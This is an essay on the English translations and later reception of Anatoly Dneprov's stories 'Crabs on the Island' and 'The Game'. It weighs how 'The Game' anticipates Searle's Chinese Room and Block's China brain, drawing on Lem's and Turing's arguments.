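# Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" and "The Game": English translations and later reception

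## Dneprov and the English translations of his stories, 1958–1991

Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Petrovich Mitskevich (1919–1975), a Soviet physicist who wrote science fiction. His usual subject was cybernetics, which in Soviet usage included most of computer science. Writers on philosophy and artificial intelligence now cite two of his short stories as early versions of ideas that later became famous under other people's names. "Crabs on the Island" (1958) is about machines that copy themselves and begin to evolve, and "The Game" (1961) is about a crowd of people who act out the workings of a computer. The two stories reached English readers half a century apart, which matters when judging who could have borrowed from whom.

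Very little about Dneprov's life is on record. The fullest account in English, hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018), is one paragraph long and gives no sources. According to it, he graduated in physics from Moscow State University in 1941, went to war, and joined military intelligence in 1943. He reportedly served as translator and assistant to Marshal Zhukov at the German surrender on 8 May 1945, took a doctorate in physics in 1952 and left the army in 1956. He then worked at a research institute, ran a department of the popular-science magazine *Tekhnika Molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth"), and published fiction from 1958 until his death. Some of these claims need documentary evidence, especially the claim that he also took part in the African campaign against Rommel, which would have been an unusual posting for a Soviet officer.

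In "Crabs on the Island," an engineer named Cookling lands on a bare island with a self-replicating machine, a small metal crab that builds copies of itself from metal bars. The copies are never quite exact, and once the metal runs out the crabs take one another apart for material, so the better designs survive.

In "The Game", fourteen hundred young mathematicians sit in a stadium for several hours and pass binary numbers to one another by fixed rules, without knowing why. They learn the next day that together they ran a program that translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows, into Russian. Readers now usually meet the story as a forerunner of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules to answer questions in Chinese well enough to pass for a speaker, without understanding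 the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

### Three translations in one year

The Soviet magazine *Znanie—Sila* ("Knowledge is Power") published "Crabs on the Island" in its eleventh issue of 1958, under a title that means roughly "The crabs are walking across the island". A Russian anthology reprinted it in 1959, which is why some English-language credits give that as the year of the original. No English version came out until 1968, when three appeared under different titles.

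The best guide to them is a bibliography in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*. There Terra and Philmus (1991), in *Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation*, tried to list everything in the genre from about 1790 to 1990 that a reader without Russian could get hold of. Their working rule was that different English titles for one story normally mean different translations. Filled out with translators' names from other sources, their entry for the crabs comes to this:

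| English title | First printing | Translator | Reprints to 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crabs on the Island" | *The Molecular Cafe* (Mir, Moscow, 1968), pp. 29–58 | Not named | None listed |
| "The Island of the Crabs" | *International Science Fiction* no. 2 (US, June 1968), pp. 49–62 | James J. Karambelas | *Other Worlds, Other Seas*, ed. Darko Suvin (Random House, 1970; Berkley, 1972) |
| "Crabs Take Over the Island" | *Soviet Literature* no. 5 (Moscow, 1968), pp. 91–111 | Probably George Yankovsky | *Russian Science Fiction, 1969*, ed. Robert Magidoff (New York University Press, 1969); *Science Fact/Fiction* (Scott, Foresman, 1974) |

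The translator of Mir's paperback *The Molecular Cafe* will probably remain unknown. Big Sky Library's online catalogue entry for the book lists a preface by the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the best-known Soviet science fiction writers of the time, but no translator. Later reference works name the Strugatskys as the editors, although the book itself doesn't name any.

SF in Translation's *Russian—Serbian*, an online list arranged by author, credits Karambelas with the second version in both the magazine and Suvin's anthology. He also translated the two other Dneprov stories that Suvin used, "Interview With a Traffic Policeman" and "The S\*T\*A\*P\*L\*E Farm".

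Sources credit the third version to two different translators, though it should be a single translation. SF in Translation names Helen Saltz Jacobson as translator of the text in Magidoff's 1969 anthology, and Translated SF's *Russian Science Fiction, 1969* credits her with the whole book. But according to Schlock Value's *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov*, a blogger's review of the story as printed in the 1974 American school textbook, the translator there is George Yankovsky and the text comes from Magidoff's anthology.

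Yankovsky is the more likely translator. Terra and Philmus note that Magidoff's 1969 volume credits its translations separately, whereas Jacobson translated the whole of the 1968 volume that came before it. They also treat the 1969 text of the crab story as a reprint from *Soviet Literature*. The story printed just before it in the anthology, Vladlen Bakhnov's "Speaking of Demonology", also came from the May 1968 issue of *Soviet Literature*. Terra and Philmus give its translator as V. Talmy, but SF in Translation credits both stories to Jacobson. It looks very much as though somebody carried her name over from the 1968 book to everything in the next one. Yankovsky was also translating Soviet science fiction at this time. The Moscow publisher Mir brought out his English version of *Horsemen from Nowhere*, a novel by Alexander and Sergei Abramov, in 1969.

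This is not quite proof. Terra and Philmus can use the word "reprint" loosely. They call the 1964 New York text of Dneprov's "The Maxwell Equations" a reprint of the Moscow translation, but their key credits the whole 1964 book to a different translator, Doris Johnson. Also, only the textbook explicitly names Yankovsky as the translator of "Crabs on the Island". Still, a textbook publisher clearing permissions had a reason to get the name right, and a blanket credit in an online list is an easy mistake to make.

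### Moscow's publishers and American anthologists

Soviet science fiction came into English by two routes. One began in Moscow, where state publishers produced English books for readers abroad. These publishers were the Foreign Languages Publishing House in the early 1960s, then Mir, and in the 1980s Raduga. The Writers' Union of the USSR also published a monthly magazine, *Soviet Literature*, which devoted its May 1968 issue to science fiction and did the same several times in the 1980s.

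In a passage that The Mitr reproduces in *The Molecular Cafe (Soviet Science Fiction Stories)*, Mir expresses the hope that its paperback "will promote understanding between our nations". Mir also describes the contents as work of the last three or four years. "Crabs on the Island" was already ten years old, so a foreign reader in 1968 would have thought the story newer than it was.

Soviet science fiction also reached English readers through American editors. According to sfadb, a database of science fiction awards and anthologies, this began in 1962, when Collier Books published two slim volumes of Soviet stories with introductions by Isaac Asimov. They were possibly the first anthologies of translated science fiction for American readers, and they stayed in print for a decade because Asimov's name was on the covers. New York University Press followed with Magidoff's anthologies in 1964,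 1968 and 1969. Mirra Ginsburg published several collections of stories she chose and translated herself. In 1977 Macmillan began a "Best of Soviet Science Fiction" series, most of it with introductions by the American writer Theodore Sturgeon.

Karambelas's version first appeared in *International Science Fiction*. According to Big Sky Library, the American writer Frederik Pohl created and edited the magazine, which ran for only two issues, in 1967 and 1968. The second issue included two stories by Dneprov, and Larque Press later named "Crabs on the Island" as one of its highlights.

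The two routes often crossed. Asimov indicated that the stories in the Collier books had been chosen with American readers in mind, but Terra and Philmus found the contents apparently identical to those of two volumes that the Foreign Languages Publishing House had issued in 1960 and 1961. If they are right, the stories were chosen in Moscow. Dneprov's first story in English, "Siema", came out in Moscow in 1960, in *The Heart of the Serpent*, and in New York two years later, in Collier's *More Soviet Science Fiction*.

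"Crabs on the Island" reached English-language readers by both routes. Karambelas's translation took the American route, appearing first in Pohl's magazine and then in Suvin's book. Suvin, a literary critic, included work from outside the Soviet Union and gave about a third of the volume to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Dneprov's three stories come at the end, according to the ECU Libraries catalogue's contents list for the 1972 paperback. Magidoff republished the *Soviet Literature* translation abroad in a 210-page hardcover that sold for $6.95. ECU Libraries' *Russian science fiction, 1969* lists the story alongside eleven other pieces in the book, including an essay on the genre and a set of robot jokes.

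The story was then reprinted in *Science Fact/Fiction*, a Scott, Foresman textbook, which may have given it its widest audience. Two people who commented on the Schlock Value review had read it in high school, one of them as a senior in 1979, and that reader still owned a copy of the textbook. If the Yankovsky credit is right, American teenagers in the 1970s were reading a translation that the Soviet Writers' Union had paid for. Little in the story would have suggested a Soviet origin to them. Cookling works for an unnamed country's Admiralty, the narrator goes by Bud, and the Schlock Value reviewer remarked that the themes did not seem particularly Soviet.

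Publishers and critics of the period wrote little about Dneprov himself. Progress Publishers, another Moscow house, described cybernetics as his "favourite subject" and singled out the "scientific authenticity" of his writing. Magidoff and Suvin each supplied a short biographical note. "The Purple Mummy" came out in New York in 1968, in the anthology *Path into the Unknown*. That September, Algis Budrys, who reviewed books for the American magazine *Galaxy*, compared it to the work of Eando Binder, a name that two brothers had used in the American pulp magazines of the 1930s. The comparison grouped Dneprov with writers a generation older than the fashionable ones, and it is a fair sign that Americans then saw him as a competent author of gadget stories. Neither Budrys's comparison nor Progress's description concerned machines that evolve.

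### The story that nobody translated

Terra and Philmus list eleven stories by Dneprov in English, some in two or three translations, but not "The Game". The eleven are "Crabs on the Island", "Siema", "The Maxwell Equations", "Fifth State", "The Purple Mummy", "The Heroic Feat", "The World in Which I Disappeared", "Formula for Immortality", "When Questions Are Asked", "Interview with a Traffic Policeman" and "The S\*T\*A\*P\*L\*E Farm". The earliest printing dates from 1960 and the latest from 1989, when Raduga named an anthology after "When Questions Are Asked".

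Translators also took up Dneprov's work from the time of "The Game". *Znanie—Sila* ran "The World in Which I Disappeared" in its second issue of 1961 and "The Game" in its fifth. In the first story, a dead man takes part in an experiment run by a Dr Woodrop. Ginsburg translated it for the same issue of *International Science Fiction* that Larque Press describes and for her own anthology *Last Door to Aiya*, both in 1968, and Roger DeGaris made a new translation for Macmillan in the early 1980s. "The Game" was not translated into English in this period.

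Terra and Philmus date four of the translated stories to 1960, 1962, 1963 and 1965, the years in which Dneprov published Russian collections named after them. Three of the four had appeared in magazines earlier. This suggests that people abroad knew him through his books and did not go through back issues of *Znanie—Sila*. "The Game" takes up three magazine pages and was never the title story of a collection, so they could easily have missed it.

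Terra and Philmus's bibliography lists no English translation of "The Game", but one could still have been published. They expected to have missed some items, and they generally left out translations in journals that were not mainly about science fiction or utopian writing. A version in a general magazine that Moscow published in English, such as *Sputnik*, could therefore be absent from their bibliography. SF in Translation's list also lacks the story, but this adds little evidence, since that list is clearly less complete and also omits "Siema" and "Fifth State".

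"The Game" did not appear in any of the Soviet-era English anthologies, whether published in Moscow, New York or London. The earliest known English version is A. Rudenko's 2018 translation for hardproblem.ru.

"The Game" did appear in Bulgarian in 1985, when the Varna publisher Georgi Bakalov included it in *The Clay God*, a volume of Dneprov's stories in its "Galaxy" series. English readers had been able to choose among three translations of "Crabs on the Island" since 1968, and Searle had published his Chinese Room argument in 1980.

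## "The Game" and its first critics, 1961–1964

The first argument over "The Game" was in Russian and Polish. Dneprov had a character in the story raise one objection. A Soviet cyberneticist then made a better one in *Znanie—Sila*. Stanisław Lem reported the cyberneticist's objection in 1964 and added an argument of his own.

### A computer made of mathematicians

In the English text at hardproblem.ru, the narrator is a delegate to a congress of young mathematicians. Professor Zarubin has asked all fourteen hundred delegates to give up their Sunday for a "purely mathematical game" at the Lenin Stadium. His organiser, Ivan Klochko, spends the Saturday giving each team a binary number and explaining how to number its members in the same way. He warns them that the game will take three or four hours and that one person giving up will ruin it. On the field, orange lines mark each team's place,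 and one team forms a block seven people by six.

Play starts at ten. Zarubin reads binary numbers from the northern stand to a delegate called Sagirov, who passes each one to the right, to the left or behind him, depending on its first digits. The other players add their own number to whatever reaches them and pass it on in a direction that depends on the result, though some have different jobs. The narrator, for example, sits between two teams and cuts every number down to its first four digits, so when he hears 111010 he tells the girl in front of him 1110. At the edge of the field, Klochko writes down what the corner player tells him.

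Nobody could build a working computer from the rules as the narrator reports them. A number that starts with two ones should go to the right under one rule and to the back under another, and he breaks off with "And so forth" just as the rules get complicated. But it is clear enough that each player needs only a short rule and somebody to pass the result to.

By the third hour the players are hot and bored. A student from Saratov, who has been receiving numbers from the narrator, feels dizzy and walks out. The narrator then passes his numbers to the young man on her left, and the game ends about fifteen minutes later.

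The next day Zarubin asks the delegates whether they know what they were doing and whether any of them speaks Portuguese. None does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation they produced, which in English reads "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort". Zarubin explains that they had been acting as a Ural, a Soviet computer then in production. The Georgian delegates held the program, the Ukrainians the grammar rules and the Russians the dictionary.

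These details vary between editions. The 1985 Bulgarian translation, *Игра*, has fifteen hundred players, and the machine is an "Altai". The Bulgarian volume lists three Russian collections from 1965 to 1971 as its sources, so Dneprov or an editor may have changed the text after the magazine printed it. The Bulgarian also clarifies an odd phrase in the English. Zarubin tells the players that some of them were each "a total mechanism", where the Bulgarian word means an adder, the part of a computer that adds two numbers.

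### The garbled word and the speed of the stadium

"Ekkedt" is the English translator's invention. In the Russian, the word for "by efforts" has eight letters, and four of them came out wrong.

Only the last word of the sentence is wrong, because the student left near the end, when the rest had presumably reached Klochko's notebook. If her absence had disrupted the dictionary search, the result would probably have been a wrong word or no word at all. Instead the word is misspelled, so the fault probably came later, while the digits for its letters were being passed to Klochko and nobody was there to do the student's step. A translator who understood the sentence would have known that "ekkedt" could not be right, but the error went uncaught because the stadium had no rule for checking that its output was a word.

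The nonsense word is not a sign that thinking was absent. People with some kinds of brain damage also produce nonsense words in otherwise fluent speech, and nobody concludes from this that healthy brains don't think.

By a rough estimate, the fourteen hundred people in "The Game" worked much more slowly than a Ural. The narrator handles at least seventy numbers by the third hour and five more before the end. If everyone was as busy as he was, the crowd passed 1,400 × 75 = 105,000 messages in four hours, or about seven a second. The usual figure for the first Ural is 100 operations a second, and later models were much faster. If every message counts as a full machine operation, the first Ural would have needed 105,000 ÷ 100 = 1,050 seconds, or seventeen and a half minutes.

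That greatly overestimates the stadium's computing power. A message carries a few digits from one person to the next, whereas a single Ural operation could add two numbers of 36 binary digits each. If one operation takes a hundred messages, which is only a guess, the whole game comes to 1,050 operations, or about ten seconds of the machine's time. The Portuguese sentence has ten words, so that leaves roughly a hundred operations per word for the dictionary search, the grammar and the Russian spelling. A toy program with a tiny dictionary might just manage it. Zarubin admits that a living machine would need far more time than an electronic one, and his argument doesn't depend on speed. But the program run in the stadium must have been very small, which matters to whether it could have understood anything.

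### Zarubin's argument and Golovin's objection

Zarubin believes that the game has settled the question before the congress, which is whether machines can think. His reasoning, spread over several speeches, comes to this:

1. The players together carried out the operations of a computer, and those operations translated a sentence from Portuguese.
2. No player knew Portuguese or knew that a translation was going on.
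3. So if there was any thought about the sentence, it did not belong to any of the players.
4. There are no thoughts of that kind, floating free of the people involved.
5. So the translation took place without thought.
6. An electronic computer carries out the same operations with radio tubes, semiconductors and magnetic parts, and even believers in electronic brains don't claim that these parts can think.
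7. Therefore a computer does not think, however well it imitates thinking.

The only delegate who objects is the narrator's roommate, Anton Golovin, "the cybernetics nut". Before the lecture, when the narrator said that a machine only does what somebody has programmed it to do, Golovin asked whether the narrator himself lived without a program. The narrator claimed to have written his own. Golovin doubted it, and added that a large machine could write its own programs too.

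After the lecture Golovin points out that the players acted as single switches or neurons, and nobody has ever said that a single neuron thinks. "A thought is the joint product of numerous neurons!" he says. This is an early form of what philosophers now call the systems reply, the objection that understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system and not to its parts. Zarubin answers that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that the people producing them could not know, something like Hegel's world-mind. At this Golovin stops short and sits down.

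Zarubin makes the idea sound silly but gives no reason to reject it, and step 4 has no other support. Without that step, he is only inferring "the whole does not understand" from "no part understands", and inferences of this form are unreliable. No single molecule of water is liquid, but a glass of water is. Similarly, no neuron in Zarubin's head understands Russian, but he does. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. If no part of an object weighs anything, neither does the object. Zarubin would need to show that understanding is like weight, and his own brain seems to be a counterexample.

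Zarubin could avoid this problem by naming a difference between a brain and the stadium. He may offer one in his closing speech, where he calls thinking "a higher form of motion of living matter". That is the language of official Soviet philosophy, which followed Friedrich Engels in ranking physical, chemical, biological and mental processes as successively higher forms of motion. It was also part of a continuing dispute. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, traces the assumptions of later Soviet research to the debates that came with cybernetics in the 1950s. But this difference doesn't help Zarubin, because every component of his machine was alive, and the stadium contained more living matter than any brain.

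Zarubin's better point is that a thought normally belongs to someone, and it is strange to say that a stadium had one. But strangeness alone doesn't decide the matter. Golovin could have replied that it is also strange for a kilogram or so of neurons to have a thought, and that people have got used to it.

Still, Golovin's objection only blocks the inference, and gives no reason to believe that the stadium understood Portuguese. There is a much simpler reason to think that it didn't. The program could turn one sentence into another, but it couldn't have answered a question about the sentence or used the words for anything else. Zarubin is therefore probably right about his stadium, whatever the players knew, but this reason doesn't support a conclusion about every possible machine.

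### What Turing actually proposed

Zarubin attributes the idea for the game to Alan Turing. He reminds the delegates of an article in which, he says, Turing wrote that one has to become a machine to find out whether machines can think. In the Bulgarian text, Dneprov also describes Turing as an American and as the leader of the cyberneticists who hold this view.

Turing, who was British, proposed a different method in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Picha (2021), in *The Gramophone*, describes Turing's aim as finding a publicly accessible criterion for saying that something has a mind. Becoming the machine would not provide such a criterion.

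Turing does raise the idea in his paper, but as a view meant to embarrass his opponents. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain unless it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, in its most extreme form, this objection means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Turing called this the solipsist point of view and expected most people to give up the objection rather than accept it.

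Dneprov had very probably read this passage or a close summary of it. Before the lecture, Golovin tells the narrator that people have only "politely agreed" that everyone can think. Turing's paper makes the same joke just after its remarks on solipsism, saying that instead of arguing it is usual to have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". A Russian translation, titled "Can a Machine Think?", came out in 1960, the year before the story, and Picha notes that Lem knew the paper from it. The title is almost word for word the question that Dneprov's delegates debate. Golovin's remark is faithful to Turing, but Zarubin credits Turing with a position that Turing was attacking. It is hard to say whether Dneprov misread the paper or wanted his professor to misread it, though Zarubin wins the debate to long applause, which makes a deliberate mistake less likely.

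The game would not satisfy a solipsist, because each delegate became only part of the machine. Asking Zarubin's players what they noticed is more like questioning a neuron than the whole machine. Searle's version comes closer to satisfying the solipsist, because one person does all the work.

### The cyberneticist's reply

Three years after the story came out, Lem retold it in *Summa Technologiae*, his treatise on the future of technology, in a chapter on how an engineer might improve on evolution. He more or less answers Dneprov while summarising him, writing that of course none of the people knew what the sentence meant, because "the system as a dynamic whole" did the translating.

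He then reports that a Russian cyberneticist had replied to the story in the magazine that printed it. The cyberneticist imagined all of humanity arranged so that each person did the job of one neuron in the brain of Zarubin, the designer in the story. Only the system as a whole would then be able to think, and none of the participants would understand what it was thinking.

Lem gives neither the author's name nor the issue. The reply should be in *Znanie—Sila* between the middle of 1961 and the publication of Lem's book in 1964, but Lem is the only known source for it, and its author remains unidentified. Lem summarizes the reply in another language, so the original may have said more, or said it differently. His account is still enough to correct the claim in *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"* (Azarov, 2022) that Dneprov's story received no response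 at all.

The reply is stronger than Golovin's objection because it uses Zarubin's own brain. Suppose the people of the world act out his neurons while he considers whether machines can think. Afterwards somebody asks them what they were thinking about, and none of them knows. By Zarubin's reasoning, no thought took place. But his neurons don't know what he is thinking about either, so by the same reasoning he doesn't think. He has to give up the inference or find a relevant difference between the crowd and his brain. In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block published a similar thought experiment, which philosophers now call the China brain.

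The reply doesn't prove that such a crowd would think. That conclusion requires functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. According to Azarov, Dneprov would have rejected functionalism. On his reading, Dneprov saw the brain as part of an organism and did not believe that an organism is a machine, whereas Searle held that the brain is a machine that can think. That view of organisms would give Zarubin the difference he needs, but it would need support from outside "The Game", where the only support for it is the remark about living matter.

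Azarov draws on Dneprov's other works, which don't all support the same view. A line in "The Maxwell Equations", the title story of Dneprov's 1960 collection, describes the sensations that make up a person's "spiritual ego" as "nothing but electrochemical impulses" travelling to and from the brain. Neither this line nor Zarubin's speeches need reflect Dneprov's own opinion.

### Lem on string and rotten apples

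Lem agreed with the cyberneticist and went further, arguing that if behaviour alone decides whether something is conscious, its material cannot matter. He said one could build a thinking machine from pieces of string or slightly rotten apples, as long as it was "a dynamic equivalent of the brain on a functional level". He compared thinking to flight, which seemed to belong only to living things until people built aeroplanes.

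Lem expected the objection that a machine might be intelligent but could never feel. On this view, a dog that touches something hot feels pain, whereas a device that cries out when a match comes near is only imitating. Lem replied that the brain has no special cells for experiencing emotions. The cells of the visual and auditory areas are practically identical and differ only in their place in the network. He thought that if a surgeon crossed the optic and auditory nerves early enough, an infant would learn to see with the part of the brain that normally hears. If feeling depends on how the cells connect, there is no obvious reason why a network made of something else couldn't feel.

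The argument depends on the "if" about behaviour. Picha points out that Lem read Turing's test in a stronger sense than Turing intended. Turing offered his test for lack of a better one, while Lem took indistinguishable behaviour to mean that the machine really was conscious. Yet Lem also quotes his own earlier definition of consciousness as a characteristic that one learns about by being the system oneself, which is surprisingly close to the view that Zarubin attributed to Turing. The two ideas are compatible if outsiders judge by behaviour and the system knows by being itself, but Lem doesn't explain why the outsiders' judgment should always be right.

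Zarubin's stadium would not have counted as intelligent by Lem's argument either. Lem defined intelligence as the ability to act in a universal way, towards goals that the system selects itself, not ones programmed in advance. The crowd running the translation program has only one task, which Zarubin chose for it.

A few pages later Lem took back part of what he had said about materials. He did not believe that anyone could actually make an intelligent agent from string, rotten apples or iron stoves, any more than a palace from feathers or soap foam. He still held that anything that did what a brain does would think, but he thought very few materials could do it.

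Lem conceded that there are too few people on Earth to stand in for the neurons of one brain, and that they would probably need telephones. They would also be slow. Each of Zarubin's players handled about 75 numbers in four hours. If we roughly assume that a neuron fires once a second on average, a crowd working at that pace would need four hours to simulate 75 seconds of brain activity.

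## How "The Game" became a cited precursor of the Chinese Room

Ten years after Lem's book, philosophers debating functionalism in the United States also began to imagine minds made of people. There is no sign that any of them had heard of Dneprov.

Lawrence Davis came first, in a talk at MIT in 1974. He took a functionalist theory of pain and imagined implementing it with telephone lines and offices full of staff, perhaps inside a giant robot. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff do their jobs in the right pattern, even if they feel nothing themselves. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, summarised the talk in 1978, and David Cole quotes that summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

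Ned Block's 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism" introduced the version that became famous, the China brain. As Cole retells it, every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers. On the chosen day, a few "input" citizens start calling, and anyone whose phone rings calls everybody on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it copies the pattern of neurons firing in a person who is in pain. Block asked whether China as a whole could plausibly be in pain when no individual citizen was.

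Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, using "scripts" of background information. Some people said that it literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), Searle proposed to test such a theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. In the passage quoted in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), the people outside call the batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", and they call what he hands back "answers". He doesn't know they use these names, and he understands no Chinese, however good the answers are.

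### Whether the Americans could have known the story

Cole writes that the arguments about functionalism arose "apparently independently" of Dneprov, and he is very likely right. No English version of "The Game" is known from before 2018, and each of the three Americans had his own reason for his argument. Functionalists said that the material of a mind doesn't matter, which gave Davis and Block a reason to try absurd materials. Searle was answering claims about Schank's program.

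If any of this earlier work did influence Davis or Block, it probably did so through Lem. His 1964 passage has all of humanity standing in for neurons, probably connected by telephone, which is much closer to Block's version than a stadium of mathematicians calling out binary numbers. But Lem's book came out in Russian in 1968, in German in 1976 and in full English translation only in 2013, and nothing suggests that Davis or Block read it in any language. Telephones are also the obvious way to connect people who are out of earshot.

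Dennett knew some of Lem's work by 1981, when he and Douglas Hofstadter published *The Mind's I*. As Picha notes, the anthology included three texts by Lem. Lem first came across the Chinese Room in the same book. None of his three texts was the passage about Dneprov, and by then all the American thought experiments were in print.

### How similar the thought experiments are

| | "The Game" (1961) | Davis (1974) | Block (1978) | Searle (1980) |
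|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | 1,400 delegates | Offices full of staff | The population of China | One man |
| What a worker knows | General rules and a personal number or task, but not the program | The duties of one office | One list of phone numbers | Every rule, but not what the symbols mean |
| What the whole does | Translates one sentence | Has the functional organisation of a system in pain | Copies the activity of a brain, for example one in pain | Answers questions in Chinese |
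| Target | The belief that machines can think | Functionalist theories of pain | Functionalism, especially about feelings | The belief that running the right program is enough for understanding |
| Conclusion | Machines don't think | Functionalism implies that the robot is in pain | It is hard to believe that the crowd feels anything | Programs alone don't produce understanding |

An article in a popular online encyclopedia now describes Dneprov's argument as "essentially identical" to Searle's. A copy republished in February 2021 only retold the plot, so somebody seems to have strengthened the wording later. The article also credits Dneprov with the view that the only way to prove that machines think is to become one, but in the story Zarubin attributes that view to the cyberneticists.

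Dneprov and Searle both replace the parts of a computer with people, choose a language that the people don't know, and conclude that imitating thought is different from thinking. Searle's way of testing a theory of mind is also close to Zarubin's idea of becoming the machine. Zarubin's description of thinking as a "form of motion of living matter" is similar to Searle's own view that biological processes in the brain cause understanding.

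But "essentially identical" goes too far. Zarubin's audience concludes that no machine can think. Searle held that brains are machines and that they think, so he concludes only that running a program is not enough for thought. He also argues against a stronger case. A translation program of 1961 looked up words and applied some grammar, so it is easy to deny that it understood Portuguese. Searle grants his opponents a program that converses in fluent Chinese, which is all they could ask of it, and still denies that it understands.

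There is a less obvious difference in the logic. A 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out Searle's argument roughly like this, where "strong AI" is his name for the view he attacks:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
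3. So strong AI is false.

Zarubin's delegates don't fit the second line, because none of them ran the program; the stadium did. Zarubin would need to say that the stadium ran a program for Portuguese without understanding Portuguese, which is what he and Golovin disagree about. Searle avoids this problem by doing all the work himself, so he can report on the thing that runs the program.

### Why the systems reply is harder to answer with a crowd

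Searle's critics also argued that the man in the room is only like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules, stored symbols and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle had heard this systems reply while giving talks, and in his paper he associated it with Berkeley, his own university.

The systems reply can sound a little desperate against the Chinese Room, because the room contains one obvious candidate for a mind, and he says he doesn't understand. In Dneprov's stadium no individual is a candidate, so the answers Zarubin gets from his audience are almost no evidence of whether the whole system understands.

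Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. "The Game" has no counterpart to this, because a delegate who memorised his own instructions would still be one switch among fourteen hundred parts.

Zarubin could have repaired his argument by giving everybody's job to one delegate, though he would then have more or less invented the Chinese Room. If the crowd passed about 105,000 messages, and each takes ten seconds to work out, the delegate would need about 292 hours, or a little over seven weeks of eight-hour days with weekends off. At the end he would have translated the sentence by himself and would still know no Portuguese.

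Even this might not settle the matter. Cole reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks it a mistake to conclude that a network doesn't understand Chinese just because a man simulating it doesn't. The lone delegate would be simulating the stadium, so by Copeland's reasoning his ignorance wouldn't show whether the stadium understood. Other critics say that a man who had memorised the program might have a second mind that understands Chinese while he does not. Searle can't rule this out just by asking the man.

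Searle eventually used a crowd too, in *Scientific American* in January 1990. His "Chinese gym" is a hall full of English speakers who act out the parts of a neural network and together answer questions in Chinese. Of all his scenarios, this is the closest to Dneprov's, and it has the same weakness. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made much the same objection as Golovin had in 1961, pointing out in their reply in the magazine that no neuron in Searle's brain understands English either, although the whole brain does.

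Block doubted that a crowd could feel pain, but he was also one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. These views are compatible, because a crowd might understand a sentence without feeling anything. Zarubin's question was about thinking, so Block's doubt about pain supports him less than it seems to.

In "The Game", Zarubin's players imitate the memory cells and switches of a Ural computer, and only Golovin compares them to neurons. The story is therefore not strictly the first version of the China brain, although some reference articles call it that. The first known crowd that acts out a brain is in the Soviet cyberneticist's reply to the story, and he used it to argue against Zarubin.

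### The rediscovery in Moscow

"The Game" came back into discussion through an interview, according to hardproblem.ru, the website of a Moscow centre for the study of consciousness. The philosophers V. V. Vasilyev and D. B. Volkov were interviewing an older colleague, A. L. Dobrokhotov, when he mentioned a science fiction story whose idea was very close to the Chinese Room. He couldn't remember who wrote it, but Egor Smirnov recognised the story from his description and told Vasilyev. A. Rudenko then translated it into English, the American philosopher Robert Howell and his wife Pamela edited the translation, and the site published it on 15 June 2018.

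Vasilyev had his own reason to be interested, an objection to Searle that Sepetyi discusses in *Can the Chinese robot think?*. Vasilyev argued that if the room had devices for collecting information about the outside world, it would be a kind of robot, and one could credit it with a mind that understands. The stadium fails by this standard too, but only because nothing connected its Portuguese words to the things they stand for, and a stadium full of transistors would fail for the same reason.

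The site's editors seem too pessimistic in thinking it quite possible that nobody would ever have identified the story without Smirnov. Lem's book names Dneprov and describes the crowd, the Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation. By 2018 the book had been available in Russian for fifty years and in English for five. Anyone who remembered the passage could have supplied Dneprov's name, but apparently few people had read Lem with Searle in mind.

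Danko Georgiev's *Quantum Information and Consciousness*, published in December 2017, six months before the translation, is another possible early mention. Reference articles on the China brain cite the book on whether minds could exist inside larger minds, but that is not evidence that Georgiev discussed Dneprov.

The website presented the translation as "a Russian Chinese Room story", so English readers saw "The Game" from the start as a forerunner of Searle's argument. A Soviet reader in 1961 would have seen it as an attack on Turing and the cyberneticists, as Zarubin says it is.

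### The Stanford Encyclopedia and Azarov

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is probably where most philosophers now learn of the story. The 2015 version of its Chinese Room entry lists three antecedents, a thought experiment by Leibniz, Turing's "paper machine" and the China brain, and doesn't mention Dneprov. A printout of the entry from 30 May 2016 still carries the April 2014 revision. The current version lists four antecedents. Cole has added Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence and a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, and he begins the section on crowds with "The Game".

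Cole also refers readers to the English translation, so he probably added the passage after June 2018. He may have added it when he revised the text and bibliography on 23 October 2024, or in an earlier revision. The passage is still in the entry, which has been updated since Searle died in 2025 and now gives his dates of birth and death. The entry opens with language models that write poems and pass exams, but Cole doesn't connect these models with Dneprov.

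His summary of the story is fair but incomplete. He says the players translated the sentence into "their native Russian", although they included Georgians, who held the program, and Ukrainians, who held the grammar. More seriously, he quotes Zarubin's conclusion but omits Golovin's objection, so readers would not know that the story contains an early systems reply.

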